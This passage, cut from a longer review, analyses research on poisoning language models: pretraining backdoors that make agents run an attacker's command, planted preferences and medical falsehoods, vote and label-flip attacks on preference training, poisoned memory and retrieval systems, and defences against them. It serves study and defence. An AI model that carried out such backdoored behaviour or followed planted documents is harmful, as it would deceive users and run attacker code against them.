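Clean control models never produced the attacker's command, and after post-training, neither did the poisoned models on a standard set of command-line requests. The poisoned models also matched the controls in general ability. At 4 billion parameters, for example, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

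Pass@32 suits an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is on any single attempt. A minority of the rare-string requests also accounts for most of the successes. If every such request had the same 1.8% chance of success per output, about 40% of them would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

Some of the gap between the two triggers (92.7% versus 10.5%) may come from the requests that contained them. Hu and colleagues put the natural trigger into requests to set up software, sometimes from a remote script, where downloading and running something is a sensible reply. They put the rare string into unrelated tasks, such as checking when files last changed, and excluded tasks that involved downloads or installation.

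They also repeated those tasks without the rare string to check that it was responsible, and the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of outputs. They report no equivalent check for the natural trigger, in which the same setup requests contain a neutral path. Company paths absent from the poison worked about as well as paths that had appeared in it (92.0% against 92.2% after SFT at the largest size), so the model had learned a general pattern, but that pattern might be broader than the company's name.

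### Why ordinary prose lasted longer

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison. One imitated transcripts of an agent receiving the trigger and issuing the command. The other consisted of ordinary documents, such as manual pages, forum answers and change notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. With the natural trigger and a 4-billion-parameter model, the documents reached a Pass@32 of 92.7% after post-training, compared with 3.2% for the transcripts.

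Their explanation is that transcripts teach a habit of replying, while prose teaches something closer to a belief. The dishwasher company's assistant, for example, might learn the false claim that the warranty lasts one year from many chats in which an assistant states it, or from many manuals and reviews that mention it. Later training on well-behaved support chats gives the model practice in replying differently, which may overwrite what it learned from the earlier chats. But unless the new chats happen to discuss the warranty, they don't contradict what it learned from the manuals and reviews, and the model can still use the claim when a customer asks.

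An attacker who writes the poison as prose also doesn't have to guess the developer's chat format. When Hu and colleagues tested the backdoor in that format after pretraining, it was usually weak because the model had not yet learned to work as an agent. SFT on clean data then made the planted knowledge usable by teaching the model to answer requests with commands. For the natural trigger at 1.7 billion parameters, Pass@32 rose from 2.9% to 55.9%. DPO and reinforcement learning changed it little.

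This account of habits and beliefs fits the results, but Hu and colleagues did not test it separately. The poisoned prose also came in 50 styles, compared with 20 for the transcripts, so variety may explain part of the prose's advantage. Either way, a filter that looks for odd chat transcripts in web text would remove the transcripts but miss the prose, which was the stronger poison.

Lower doses weakened the attack sharply. With the rare string and a single 4-billion-parameter run at each dose, Pass@32 was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). Hu and colleagues attribute the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% to noise, and it seems unlikely that a twentieth of the poison would work better. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded at any model size they tried.

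That zero result is consistent with the 250-document result from Souly and colleagues. Documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. The agent also had to reproduce a specific command after extensive post-training, whereas Souly and colleagues tested for random text right after pretraining.

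### Preferences and false facts without a secret trigger

Unlike a backdoor, a planted preference can affect anyone who asks about the subject, but clean data on that subject can weaken it. Graf and colleagues measured how well such preferences survive post-training.

The experiment used three pairs of rival companies: two car makers, two aircraft makers and two vaccine makers. For each pair, the researchers wrote 60 short texts in which a question about the two companies was followed by an answer favouring the one the attacker had chosen. They used 40 for training and kept 20 for testing. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then put each through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on clean data. The table shows how much more often models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% favoured the attacker's company than clean models of the same size did.

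| Parameters | Poison tokens | Shift before SFT | Shift after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points |
| 260 million | 10 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 709 million | 28 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 52 million | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Before SFT, the shift was about the same at every model size. After SFT, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest, even though the largest had been trained on 20 times as much poisoned text. The remaining 2.6 points may be partly noise, because each figure averages only three experiments, one for each pair of companies, with 20 test items each.

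SFT also removed most of the difference in effect between poison rates. When Graf and colleagues cut the rate for the largest model to 0.001%, the shift was 11.2 points before SFT and 2.3 points after it. At a rate of 0.1%, a hundred times higher, the shift after SFT was only 0.3 points larger.

In this experiment, less conspicuous poison did not last longer. Without labels marking the question and the answer, the poison shifted the largest model by 18.2 points before SFT and not at all afterwards. With simple question-and-answer labels, a shift of 2.2 points remained after SFT. This seems to conflict with the success of prose in the agent experiment, but the unlabelled texts here were still questions followed by answers, and they were far less varied. There were only 40 short texts, so the largest model must have read each one more than ten thousand times to reach the highest dose, whereas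 Hu and colleagues generated around 500,000 documents across thousands of topics.

Poisoning with false facts is more serious than poisoning with brand preferences. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) added medical misinformation written by a language model to a commonly used training dataset. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their finding that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This required 2,000 articles. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, the poisoned models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change.

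TechSpot reports that the models also gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the attacker had not targeted, and that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the lowest dose of poisoned data. The 7% figure is the total error rate, without subtracting the error rate of a clean control.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a 70-billion-parameter model would need 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They multiplied the 2,000 articles by 20 because the larger model was trained on 20 times as much text, which assumes that the attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned text. For false medical claims, that may be a better assumption than a constant count, because a larger collection also contains more accurate writing about vaccines, while it need not contain more examples of an invented trigger.

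Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, studied a case between a backdoor and a general bias. They fine-tuned existing chat models on ordinary instruction data mixed with prompts in African American Vernacular English, paired with replies expressing racist stereotypes. The trigger was the dialect itself instead of a secret phrase, so people who write in it would set off the behaviour just by asking a question.

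The clearest results came from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A toxicity classifier scored its replies to dialect prompts at 0.6 without poison and 66.1 after training on 200 poisoned examples among 15,000 clean ones. For the same prompts in Standard American English, the score rose from 0.3 to 7.4. An average over all prompts could hide most of that harm if few test prompts used the dialect.

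Abbas and colleagues also conclude that even minimal poisoning increases toxicity and that larger models are more vulnerable, but their figures support this only weakly. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 5.3 on dialect prompts without poison, and four of its six poisoned versions scored lower. With 200 poisoned examples, its score fell from 35.1 to 2.4 when the number of clean examples increased from about 4,000 to 15,000, while the smaller model's score rose. The scores vary too erratically to support a trend with dose or model size, although the largest increases are hard to dismiss.

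### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Hu and colleagues found that planted behaviour survives post-training better in larger models, whereas Graf and colleagues found that it survives worse. Both groups planted poison in pretraining and post-trained the models on clean data, but they tested different ranges of model size, which explains much of the disagreement. Most of the decline that Graf and colleagues measured occurred between 65 million and 709 million parameters, while Hu and colleagues' smallest agent had 600 million. Where the ranges overlap, the preference shift did not fall. It was 0.9 points at 709 million parameters and 2.6 at 1.3 billion, though both are small enough to be noise.

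Post-training also affects the behaviours differently. Clean chats or command-line tasks are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so training on them does little to remove the model's reply to it. A preference between two companies affects answers to ordinary questions, so general training on balanced or cautious answers could weaken it without mentioning either company. If larger models learn more from each clean example, as they seem to from each poisoned one, they might keep the triggered reply but lose the company preference. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested it.

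The measurements favour different models. An agent succeeded only if it wrote a complete working command containing the attacker's web address. A very small model might have learned the connection but been unable to reproduce the address, in which case part of the rise in success with model size reflects general ability. Graf and colleagues only compared the probabilities a model assigned to two sentences, a test on which even their smallest model could show a preference. Pass@32 does not explain the disagreement, since the agents' success rate per output also rose with size.

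The two groups also measured the poison's survival from different starting points. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its poison, where the effect was strongest, and then measured how much of the effect SFT removed. Hu and colleagues tested base models in a chat format the models had never learned, so the measured effect starts low and SFT can raise it. These choices partly explain why the effect fell sharply in the first experiment and rose in the second.

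The experiments also differed in the amount of training data. Every agent read 100 billion tokens, which is about 170 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at 40, so their larger models read more poison at any given rate, yet they lost more of the effect. In the agent experiment, model size and tokens per parameter changed together.

Additional runs by Hu and colleagues did not follow their trend of attack success rising with model size. They gave each size a training set proportional to its parameter count and planted 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger. Pass@32 after post-training was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs in the main experiment varied widely, so these results do not show that the largest model is safer. But they do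 weaken the claim that attack success rises with size in every configuration.

The three groups' low doses make the role of the behaviour easier to see, because they are nearly equal in tokens.

| Experiment | Dose | Poison tokens | Effect before post-training | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, up to 13 billion parameters | 250 documents | About 420,000 | Strong at every size | Not tested |
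| Hu and colleagues, rare-string command, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 documents | About 500,000 | 0.1% Pass@32 | 1.4% Pass@32 |
| Graf and colleagues, brand preference, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% of tokens | About 520,000 | 11.2-point shift | 2.3-point shift |

With about half a million poisoned tokens, the backdoor produced gibberish reliably, produced a command only rarely, and shifted a preference modestly. Neither an attacker nor a tester choosing a realistic dose can therefore assume that the figure of 250 documents for one behaviour applies to another. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish survived post-training at one million tokens, so an attack may well have succeeded in the case the table leaves blank.

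Other evidence mostly suggests that larger models are more vulnerable, but it concerns different situations. Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned fine-tuning data. The models received no clean post-training afterwards, so the study measured only how easily they acquired the behaviour. Souly and colleagues also cite work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models, though the researchers had inserted them after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable only to the attack that makes a model repeat its prompt, and they found no clear pattern for their other attacks.

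On balance, larger models seem better at learning a planted rule from a few examples. Whether they also keep it through post-training probably depends on the rule and the content of the later training. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their 4-billion-parameter agent, but call for larger pretraining experiments to confirm it. A less expensive first step would be to plant a triggered command and a brand preference in the same models, give both the same post-training, and repeat each run several times.

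## Experiments on components that learn from their users

In the pretraining experiments, the attacker writes text that a model later learns from. A customer of the dishwasher company doesn't write training text, but she can rate the assistant's replies, and the company trains on her ratings. What she can teach the model depends on how preference training uses ratings to change it.

### From a customer's choice to a change in the model

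Suppose a customer asks how long the warranty lasts and the assistant shows her two replies. Reply A correctly gives two years, and reply B gives one year. She picks a reply, and the company stores the question, both replies and her choice.

The usual way to interpret such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each reply a reward r, a number for how good people find it, and assumes that

P(customer prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

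The chance of choosing A depends only on the gap between the rewards. It is 50% when the gap is zero and 80% when A's reward is 1.39 higher.

In the older method, the company trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict these rewards. Each vote pushes the gap towards the reply the customer chose. The strength of the push equals the probability the model had given to the other reply, so surprising votes count for more. When the model gives A an 80% chance of being chosen, a vote for A pushes the gap up by 0.2 and a vote for B pushes it down by 0.8. With 80 votes for A and 20 for B, the pushes cancel out (80 × 0.2 = 20 × 0.8), and training settles there. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close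 to the version it started from, called the reference model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It defines a reply's reward by how far training has changed the reply's probability:

reward = β × log(current probability / probability under the reference model)

DPO then fits the votes with the same Bradley-Terry formula. A smaller β means the language model has to change more to produce a given gap. The table shows where training to completion on these votes alone would end, with β at 0.5 and a reference model that assigned both replies equal probability.

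| Votes on the warranty question | For A (true) | For B (false) | Reward gap | Odds that the model writes A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80 | 20 | 1.39 | 16 to 1 |
| Attacker flips 10 votes | 70 | 30 | 0.85 | 5.4 to 1 |
| Attacker flips 30 votes | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Attacker adds 60 votes | 80 | 80 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Attacker flips 40 votes | 40 | 60 | −0.41 | 1 to 2.25 |

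Flipping a vote removes it from one side and adds it to the other, so here 30 flips have the same effect as 60 added votes. Both attacks have to add or flip many votes because honest customers have already voted on the question. If nobody else had compared replies about the warranty, there would be no votes against ten added votes for B, and the gap would grow until training ended.

### One user with prompts and votes

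*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with the powers of an ordinary user, who chooses the prompts and votes on the replies, while the model writes every reply. A vote can only reinforce or discourage text the model has already written, which might seem to prevent such a user from teaching it anything new.

The attacker gets around this by giving the model two sentences, one true and one false, and asking it to pick one at random. When the model picks the false one, the attacker upvotes it. The random choice matters because the attacker can't upvote a false sentence the model never writes, and another upvote teaches the model little if it always writes that sentence. In a stronger version, the attacker adds the question that other users are likely to ask, so that training links the false sentence to that question.

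GPT-5 wrote the false sentence in 43% of attempts, and Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, wrote it in 47%. Zephyr-7B, which Hillel and colleagues used for their main results, wrote it in 68%, sometimes with other text around it.

They then trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They mainly used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They planted invented animals, false financial news and the insecure coding habit of not checking that a server is what it claims to be.

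| Planted content | Chose the planted answer from a list | Gave it in reply to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 5% before, 51% after (65% with the question added) | No effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The list for the invented animals had two answers, so random guessing would pick the false one half the time. A rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model stopped rejecting the false answer, but not that it came to prefer it. The 65% and 81% figures are better evidence of a planted preference.

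The open questions are closer to real use, and the false facts showed up much less often in the model's answers to them. Up to 2,000 poisoned ratings in a set of 5,000 had no effect. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned ratings among 10,000, the model gave false answers 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the coding habit spread more easily because the model already knew how to write insecure code and only had to learn to prefer it, whereas the animal was new to it.

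Preference training can teach a model new facts if the attacker has more access than an ordinary user. When the researchers put the target question and the false answer directly into the training data with an upvote, the model gave the false answer to 93% of open questions. An ordinary user's attack seems to be harder because what the model learns stays tied to the strange prompt used to teach it.

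For the financial news, the number of poisoned ratings mattered more than their share. A hundred poisoned ratings had a statistically significant effect, and the false answer still won 73% of the time when they were diluted with 10,000 clean ones. Consistent with the vote table, Hillel and colleagues explain that the poisoned ratings all push in the same direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects does not counteract them.

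They also repeated the animal experiment with DPO and describe the result as comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the DPO result. They report 11% for the choice from a list and 5% for open questions, but don't make clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. In all these experiments, scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

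### What the simulated feedback loop left out

These experiments did not use a live service. A script assembled the poisoned examples from sentences generated in advance and assigned the votes. The researchers checked separately that models would write such sentences on request. An attacker who wanted 200 upvoted falsehoods from a model that complies 47% of the time would need about 430 attempts.

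The simulation also kept every vote. A real provider might limit the ratings it accepts from one account, discard near-identical prompts or train on a small sample of its feedback. A provider that checked its prompts would easily spot several hundred requests to choose at random between two sentences. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

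The simulated honest users did not contradict the attacker either, because their ratings came from a general collection. This is realistic for an invented animal but less so for the stock market or the company's warranty, since customers who know the right answer would vote against the wrong one. The models also trained on feedback only once, so the experiments do not show whether later rounds would gradually remove the planted answers.

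*LLM Hypnosis* shows that a few hundred votes can shift a small model's choice between texts it can already produce, provided the votes reach the training set and few people vote the other way. This is a narrower claim than the title suggests. Providers train on user feedback, and that feedback has changed how deployed models behave, so this route exists in practice.

Earlier studies gave the attacker more power. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) planted whole comparisons, including both replies, in public preference data. Poisoning 1% to 5% of the data was enough to make models mention a chosen person or company favourably or unfavourably. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 20 models and found that size alone did not make them more resistant. Both studies describe an attacker who can write to the preference data set, such as a dishonest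 annotation contractor, so their success rates would not carry over to a customer who can only vote.

### Choosing which votes to flip

Someone inside the annotation process might change existing votes without adding any text. In the warranty example, a vote for A pushes the gap up by 0.2 when the model gives A an 80% chance. Flipping the vote removes that push and adds one of 0.8 in the other direction, a total change of 1. If the model gives A a 60% chance instead, the flip removes a push of 0.4 and adds an opposite one of 0.6, which is again a total change of 1. A flip therefore changes the slope of the loss by the same amount throughout training.

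*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves that flipping a comparison changes the slope of the loss by β times the difference between the two replies' features. The proof is for DPO with a log-linear policy, a simplified language model that scores each reply by a weighted sum of fixed features. An attacker who knows the data can therefore calculate the effect of every flip before training begins. The attacker picks target parameters, calculates the slope of the clean loss there, and looks for a set of flips that cancels it. Training on the altered comparisons then ends at the target.

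The proof also gives a minimum price. The features are scaled so that one flip can change the slope by at most 2β, and so

number of flips ≥ (size of the clean slope at the target) / (2β)

If the slope is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. The slope is a sum over all the comparisons, so doubling the honest data roughly doubles both the slope and the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues cite Nika and colleagues, who found that the number of comparisons an attacker needs to add also grows in proportion to the original data.

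This appears to contradict the finding by Hillel and colleagues that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. As in pretraining, the difference probably depends on whether the clean data relate to the target. Extra honest votes on other subjects add almost nothing to the slope in the target's direction, so they barely make the attack harder.

The combined effect of flips also depends on their directions. A hundred flips that each change the slope by 1 add up to 100 if they all point the same way, but to only 10 if they are at right angles to one another. Yang and colleagues use this to derive certificates that no set of K flips can reach a given target.

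Finding the smallest set of flips is computationally hard in general. One of their two methods repeatedly picks the comparison whose flip best matches the change still needed. They tested both methods on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public data set, and both found the seven flips that produced the target. After retraining, the attacked model was 0.012 away from its target and 0.224 away from the clean model, measured by the total difference in probabilities. But the researchers had constructed the target from those seven flips, so they knew a solution existed. If an attacker chooses a different target, there may be no set of flips that reaches it.

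### Training that tolerates flipped votes

A defender can use the same calculation, because flipping a vote reverses the difference between the replies' features but leaves its length unchanged. The defender can therefore work out how much harm each comparison could do without knowing whether its vote was flipped. The potential harm is small when the two replies are nearly identical and grows as they differ more.

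In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) either remove or give less weight to the K comparisons with the greatest potential effect, where K is the largest number of flips the defender expects. They prove a limit on how far any K flips can move the model from the one that clean data would have produced. One part of the limit accounts for the flips that remain after the removal, and the other for the honest information that the defender discards.

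In their main experiment, they flipped 48,000 of 160,000 training comparisons (a 30% poison rate), which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured the damage as the divergence between the resulting model's probabilities and those of a cleanly trained model, where zero means no difference. When they flipped the comparisons with the greatest potential effect, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with removal.

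That attack flips exactly the comparisons the defence removes. The gains were much smaller when the researchers chose the flips with their own targeted method. DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model then had a divergence of 0.130, and also removing comparisons lowered it only to 0.118. A defender who does not know the attacker's strategy should expect a gain closer to this smaller one.

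In tests on three data sets, the versions that included the penalty beat ordinary DPO at poison rates of 20% to 30%, but at lower rates the information lost through removal could outweigh the benefit. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the defender discards more good data. The guarantee also covers only log-linear policies, which here were built on features from a small text-comparison model. Tests on small nonlinear policies were preliminary, and the method is promising but unproven for full language models.

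It is also a defence against flipped votes on existing comparisons. The user in *LLM Hypnosis* instead adds new ratings, and the replies in them need not differ unusually from each other.

### Poison in successive training stages

Companies often train models on instructions and on preferences in separate stages, with data from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an attacker poisons the data for more than one stage. The experiments used Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that contained an ordinary-sounding trigger phrase.

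Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals (90 examples) gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% immediately after SFT. Clean preference training then reduced the ASR to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues' pretraining backdoor for harmful answers did not persist after clean post-training either.

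Poisoning the preference data as well gave a different outcome. These are the results for the smallest model after SFT and DPO.

| Refusal examples poisoned in SFT | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better by splitting a fixed budget of 1.5% between the stages than by using it all on one. Splitting plausibly helps, but the budget is not really fixed, because the two percentages refer to different data sets. In SFT, 0.5% means about 22 examples, or 0.09% of all the SFT data. The split also raised the final ASR by only about 7 points over DPO poisoning alone, although the model learned the backdoor earlier in training.

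Poisoning both the SFT data and the preference data mattered more when PPO followed SFT. Poisoning only the SFT data, or only 5% of the preference pairs used for the reward model, had almost no effect, but doing both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models. The 1.7-billion-parameter model resisted even the combined attack.

One likely explanation is that PPO can only reinforce replies the model writes. A poisoned reward model may give harmful replies high scores, but a model that always refuses never writes one to be scored. SFT poisoning makes the model write some harmful replies, which PPO can then reinforce. The user in *LLM Hypnosis* faces the same difficulty and solves it by prompting the model to write the reply they want to reward.

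The two stages reinforced each other when the same trigger appeared in both. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated two independent attackers with different triggers, the later trigger dominated, and the SFT trigger had no measurable effect after PPO. In a pipeline of SFT, DPO and PPO, DPO on clean data largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and poisoning the reward model afterwards did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO was more likely to last.

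Some training uses no preference data. Sanderson and colleagues point to a form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer against fixed rules, for example whether a calculation is correct. An attacker cannot poison this stage through user votes because it does not use them. However, the method is of limited use to the dishwasher company because no simple program can decide whether a reply was polite or helpful.

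### Poisoned models offered for download

An attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning run has a much easier task. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. Paxton-Fear is a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and an advocate for the software-security company Semgrep (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). The attack cost less than $100 and took about an hour (Priyadarshini, *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, 2026). The French report *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes a backdoor that can run an attacker's code remotely or steal confidential data.

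*AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated summary from the news aggregator ThreatCluster, puts the number of malicious training examples at ten. This is weak evidence for an exact figure, but the figure is not absurd. Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 examples to plant a simpler behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and someone who controls the learning rate and the number of passes through the data can increase each example's effect.

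Mada describes a similar demonstration on five open-weight models with different designs in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. Each model received an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that made it insert malicious code when it worked on particular software projects. Otherwise the models behaved normally. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that both poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands.

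These demonstrations mainly show that an attacker needs little money or expertise. The attacker owns the training run, which is a different kind of access from a customer's votes. The harder part is persuading other people to download the finished model.

### Memory as a second route

An assistant can also learn from users without training, by saving notes from earlier chats. It looks up notes that resemble the new question, so a planted note can take effect immediately, while a planted vote has no effect until the next training run.

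How far the damage spreads depends on who shares the memory. If the dishwasher assistant keeps a separate store for each customer, a customer who plants a false warranty term mostly affects the answers she receives. If all customers share one store of past cases, the false term can turn up whenever another customer asks about the warranty.

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker could write entries directly into an agent's memory or document store. They searched for a trigger that makes the retriever treat any request containing it as very similar to the planted entries and unlike ordinary requests. The agent then retrieves those entries and follows the bad examples in them. Across three agents, for driving, question answering and health records, the average ASR was above 80% with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, and performance on ordinary requests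 fell by less than 1%. The attack also requires the trigger to appear in the victim's request, which an attacker usually cannot arrange just by talking to the same assistant.

*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out without direct access to the agent's memory or a trigger in the victim's request. The attacker asks questions with added guidance that leads the agent to write out faulty reasoning, which the agent saves as a record of a successful case. Over several requests, the attacker shortens the guidance until the saved question looks normal. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and may repeat the faulty reasoning. The attack works only if users share a memory and the agent saves cases without an effective check, so giving each customer a separate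 memory would block attacks between customers.

With cryptographic signatures, the software that saves a note attaches a code computed from the note's text, its author and a secret key, and later rejects any note whose code does not match. This would stop the attacker in *AgentPoison*, unless they also had the key. It would not stop MINJA by itself, because the agent writes the faulty record and would sign it like any other. Recording the author is more useful against MINJA, because the assistant could then refuse to use one customer's notes when answering another. If somebody discovered a false warranty term, the company could also find and delete everything else that came from the same account.

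## Experiments that plant false documents in a retrieval system

An assistant's memory is a small retrieval system, much like the dishwasher company's wiki search. An attacker who can edit the wiki, or publish a page that the assistant's web search will find, can influence the assistant without chatting with it.

The company's software prepares its documents before any customer asks a question. It splits each one into chunks (passages of limited length) and indexes every chunk by its words, its meaning or both. A keyword index records how often each word appears in each chunk. BM25, a widely used scoring rule, raises a chunk's score for each word it shares with the question, but by less for each repetition. At a common setting, a word that appears f times in a chunk of average length adds f / (f + 1.5) of the maximum possible score for that word, which is 0.40 for one appearance, 0.57 for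 two and 0.77 for five. An index of meanings uses an embedding model, which turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) and produces similar vectors for texts with similar meanings. A customer who asks how long her machine is "covered" can therefore find a page that says "warranty" but not "covered".

When a user asks a question, the retriever scores the chunks against it and selects the k highest-scoring ones. Some pipelines select a longer list, such as 100 chunks, and pass it to a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each chunk and keeps the best few. The language model then receives the question and the remaining chunks in a single prompt and writes the answer.

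### Two conditions for a planted document

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derive two conditions for a successful attack from this process. The retriever must return the planted text, and the text must lead the model to the attacker's answer. Because the researchers put the text into the index themselves, it is certain to be there, so the ASR is the chance that the text is retrieved multiplied by the chance that, once retrieved, it leads the model to the attacker's answer. If the retriever returns the false warranty page for 60% of questions, and the page produces the attacker's answer in half of those cases, the ASR is 30%.

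Planted texts rarely work unless they are both retrieved and written to make the model give the attacker's answer. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that merely repeated the question, those texts filled the top five search results, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to force that answer never reached the top five, and the attack succeeded 2% of the time.

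The other documents that the retriever returns also affect how often a text changes the answer. A false warranty page is more likely to change it alongside four other false pages than alongside four genuine ones, so the same text can have very different success rates in two systems.

### Five texts among millions

In the main *PoisonedRAG* experiments, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, the attacker chose a question and a wrong answer and planted five texts. For each text, a language model wrote a false passage of about 30 words, and the attacker checked that this passage alone was enough to produce the wrong answer. Getting a passage that worked took between one and three attempts on average. The attacker then put the question in front of the passage to help the system retrieve it.

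Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions from each of three public collections on eight language models. The attacker could not see or query the retriever.

| Collection | Genuine texts | ASR across eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ), from Wikipedia | 2.7 million | 88–97% |
| HotpotQA, questions that need facts from several documents | 5.2 million | 93–99% |
| MS-MARCO, from web search | 8.8 million | 89–96% |

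Five planted texts are less than 0.0002% of the NQ collection, but the system also retrieved five texts per question, and on average 96% of those were planted. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether a model gives a false answer when nearly all the retrieved texts support it. Knowing the retriever's parameters helped the attacker little, because repeating the question in each planted text already worked well.

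The scoring may have slightly overstated the attack's success. A reply counted as a success if it contained the wrong answer anywhere, even if only to reject it. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the success rate for GPT-4 on NQ fell from 97% to 92%.

### One document per question

An attacker may get only one page into the index. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack designed for this limit. One version uses a template that describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current. The other uses a language model to rewrite the template as more natural prose. AuthChain, also designed for one document, supports the false answer with invented evidence and an appeal to authority.

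Lu and colleagues compared these attacks with their own, ToxicRAG, which uses a longer story about why the accepted answer changed. They allowed each attack one document per question. These are the results on NQ with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

| Attack | A planted document ranked first | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, limited to one document | 90% | 32% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85% | 47% |
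| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 74% | 73% |
| AuthChain | 65% | 83% |
| ToxicRAG | 47% | 88% |

The attacks whose documents ranked highest in retrieval misled the model least often, so a tester who measures only retrieval could easily misjudge which attack is most dangerous. The ranking figures are flawed, though, because they count any planted document, including one written for a different question.

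Retrieval was also unusually easy. The NQ index held only 115 to 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, so the results mainly measure how often a planted document changed the answer once retrieved. Retrieval was somewhat harder in the MS-MARCO index, which held 9,139 genuine passages. ToxicRAG put a planted document in the top five for 66% of questions there and had an ASR of 61% to 63%. The closeness of these figures suggests that a planted document nearly always changed the answer once retrieved, and that most failed attacks failed because no planted document reached the top five.

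### When genuine documents compete

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) used the RAG Security Bench to test 13 attacks under common conditions. Their default system used GPT-4o-mini and retrieved five texts. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate on Natural Questions was 62%, well below the 97% originally reported, and the researchers attribute the gap to different language-model settings. Some attacks that block answers when a trigger appears did much worse than in their original papers. One of them, Phantom, never succeeded on any collection, although the researchers describe their reproduction as faithful.

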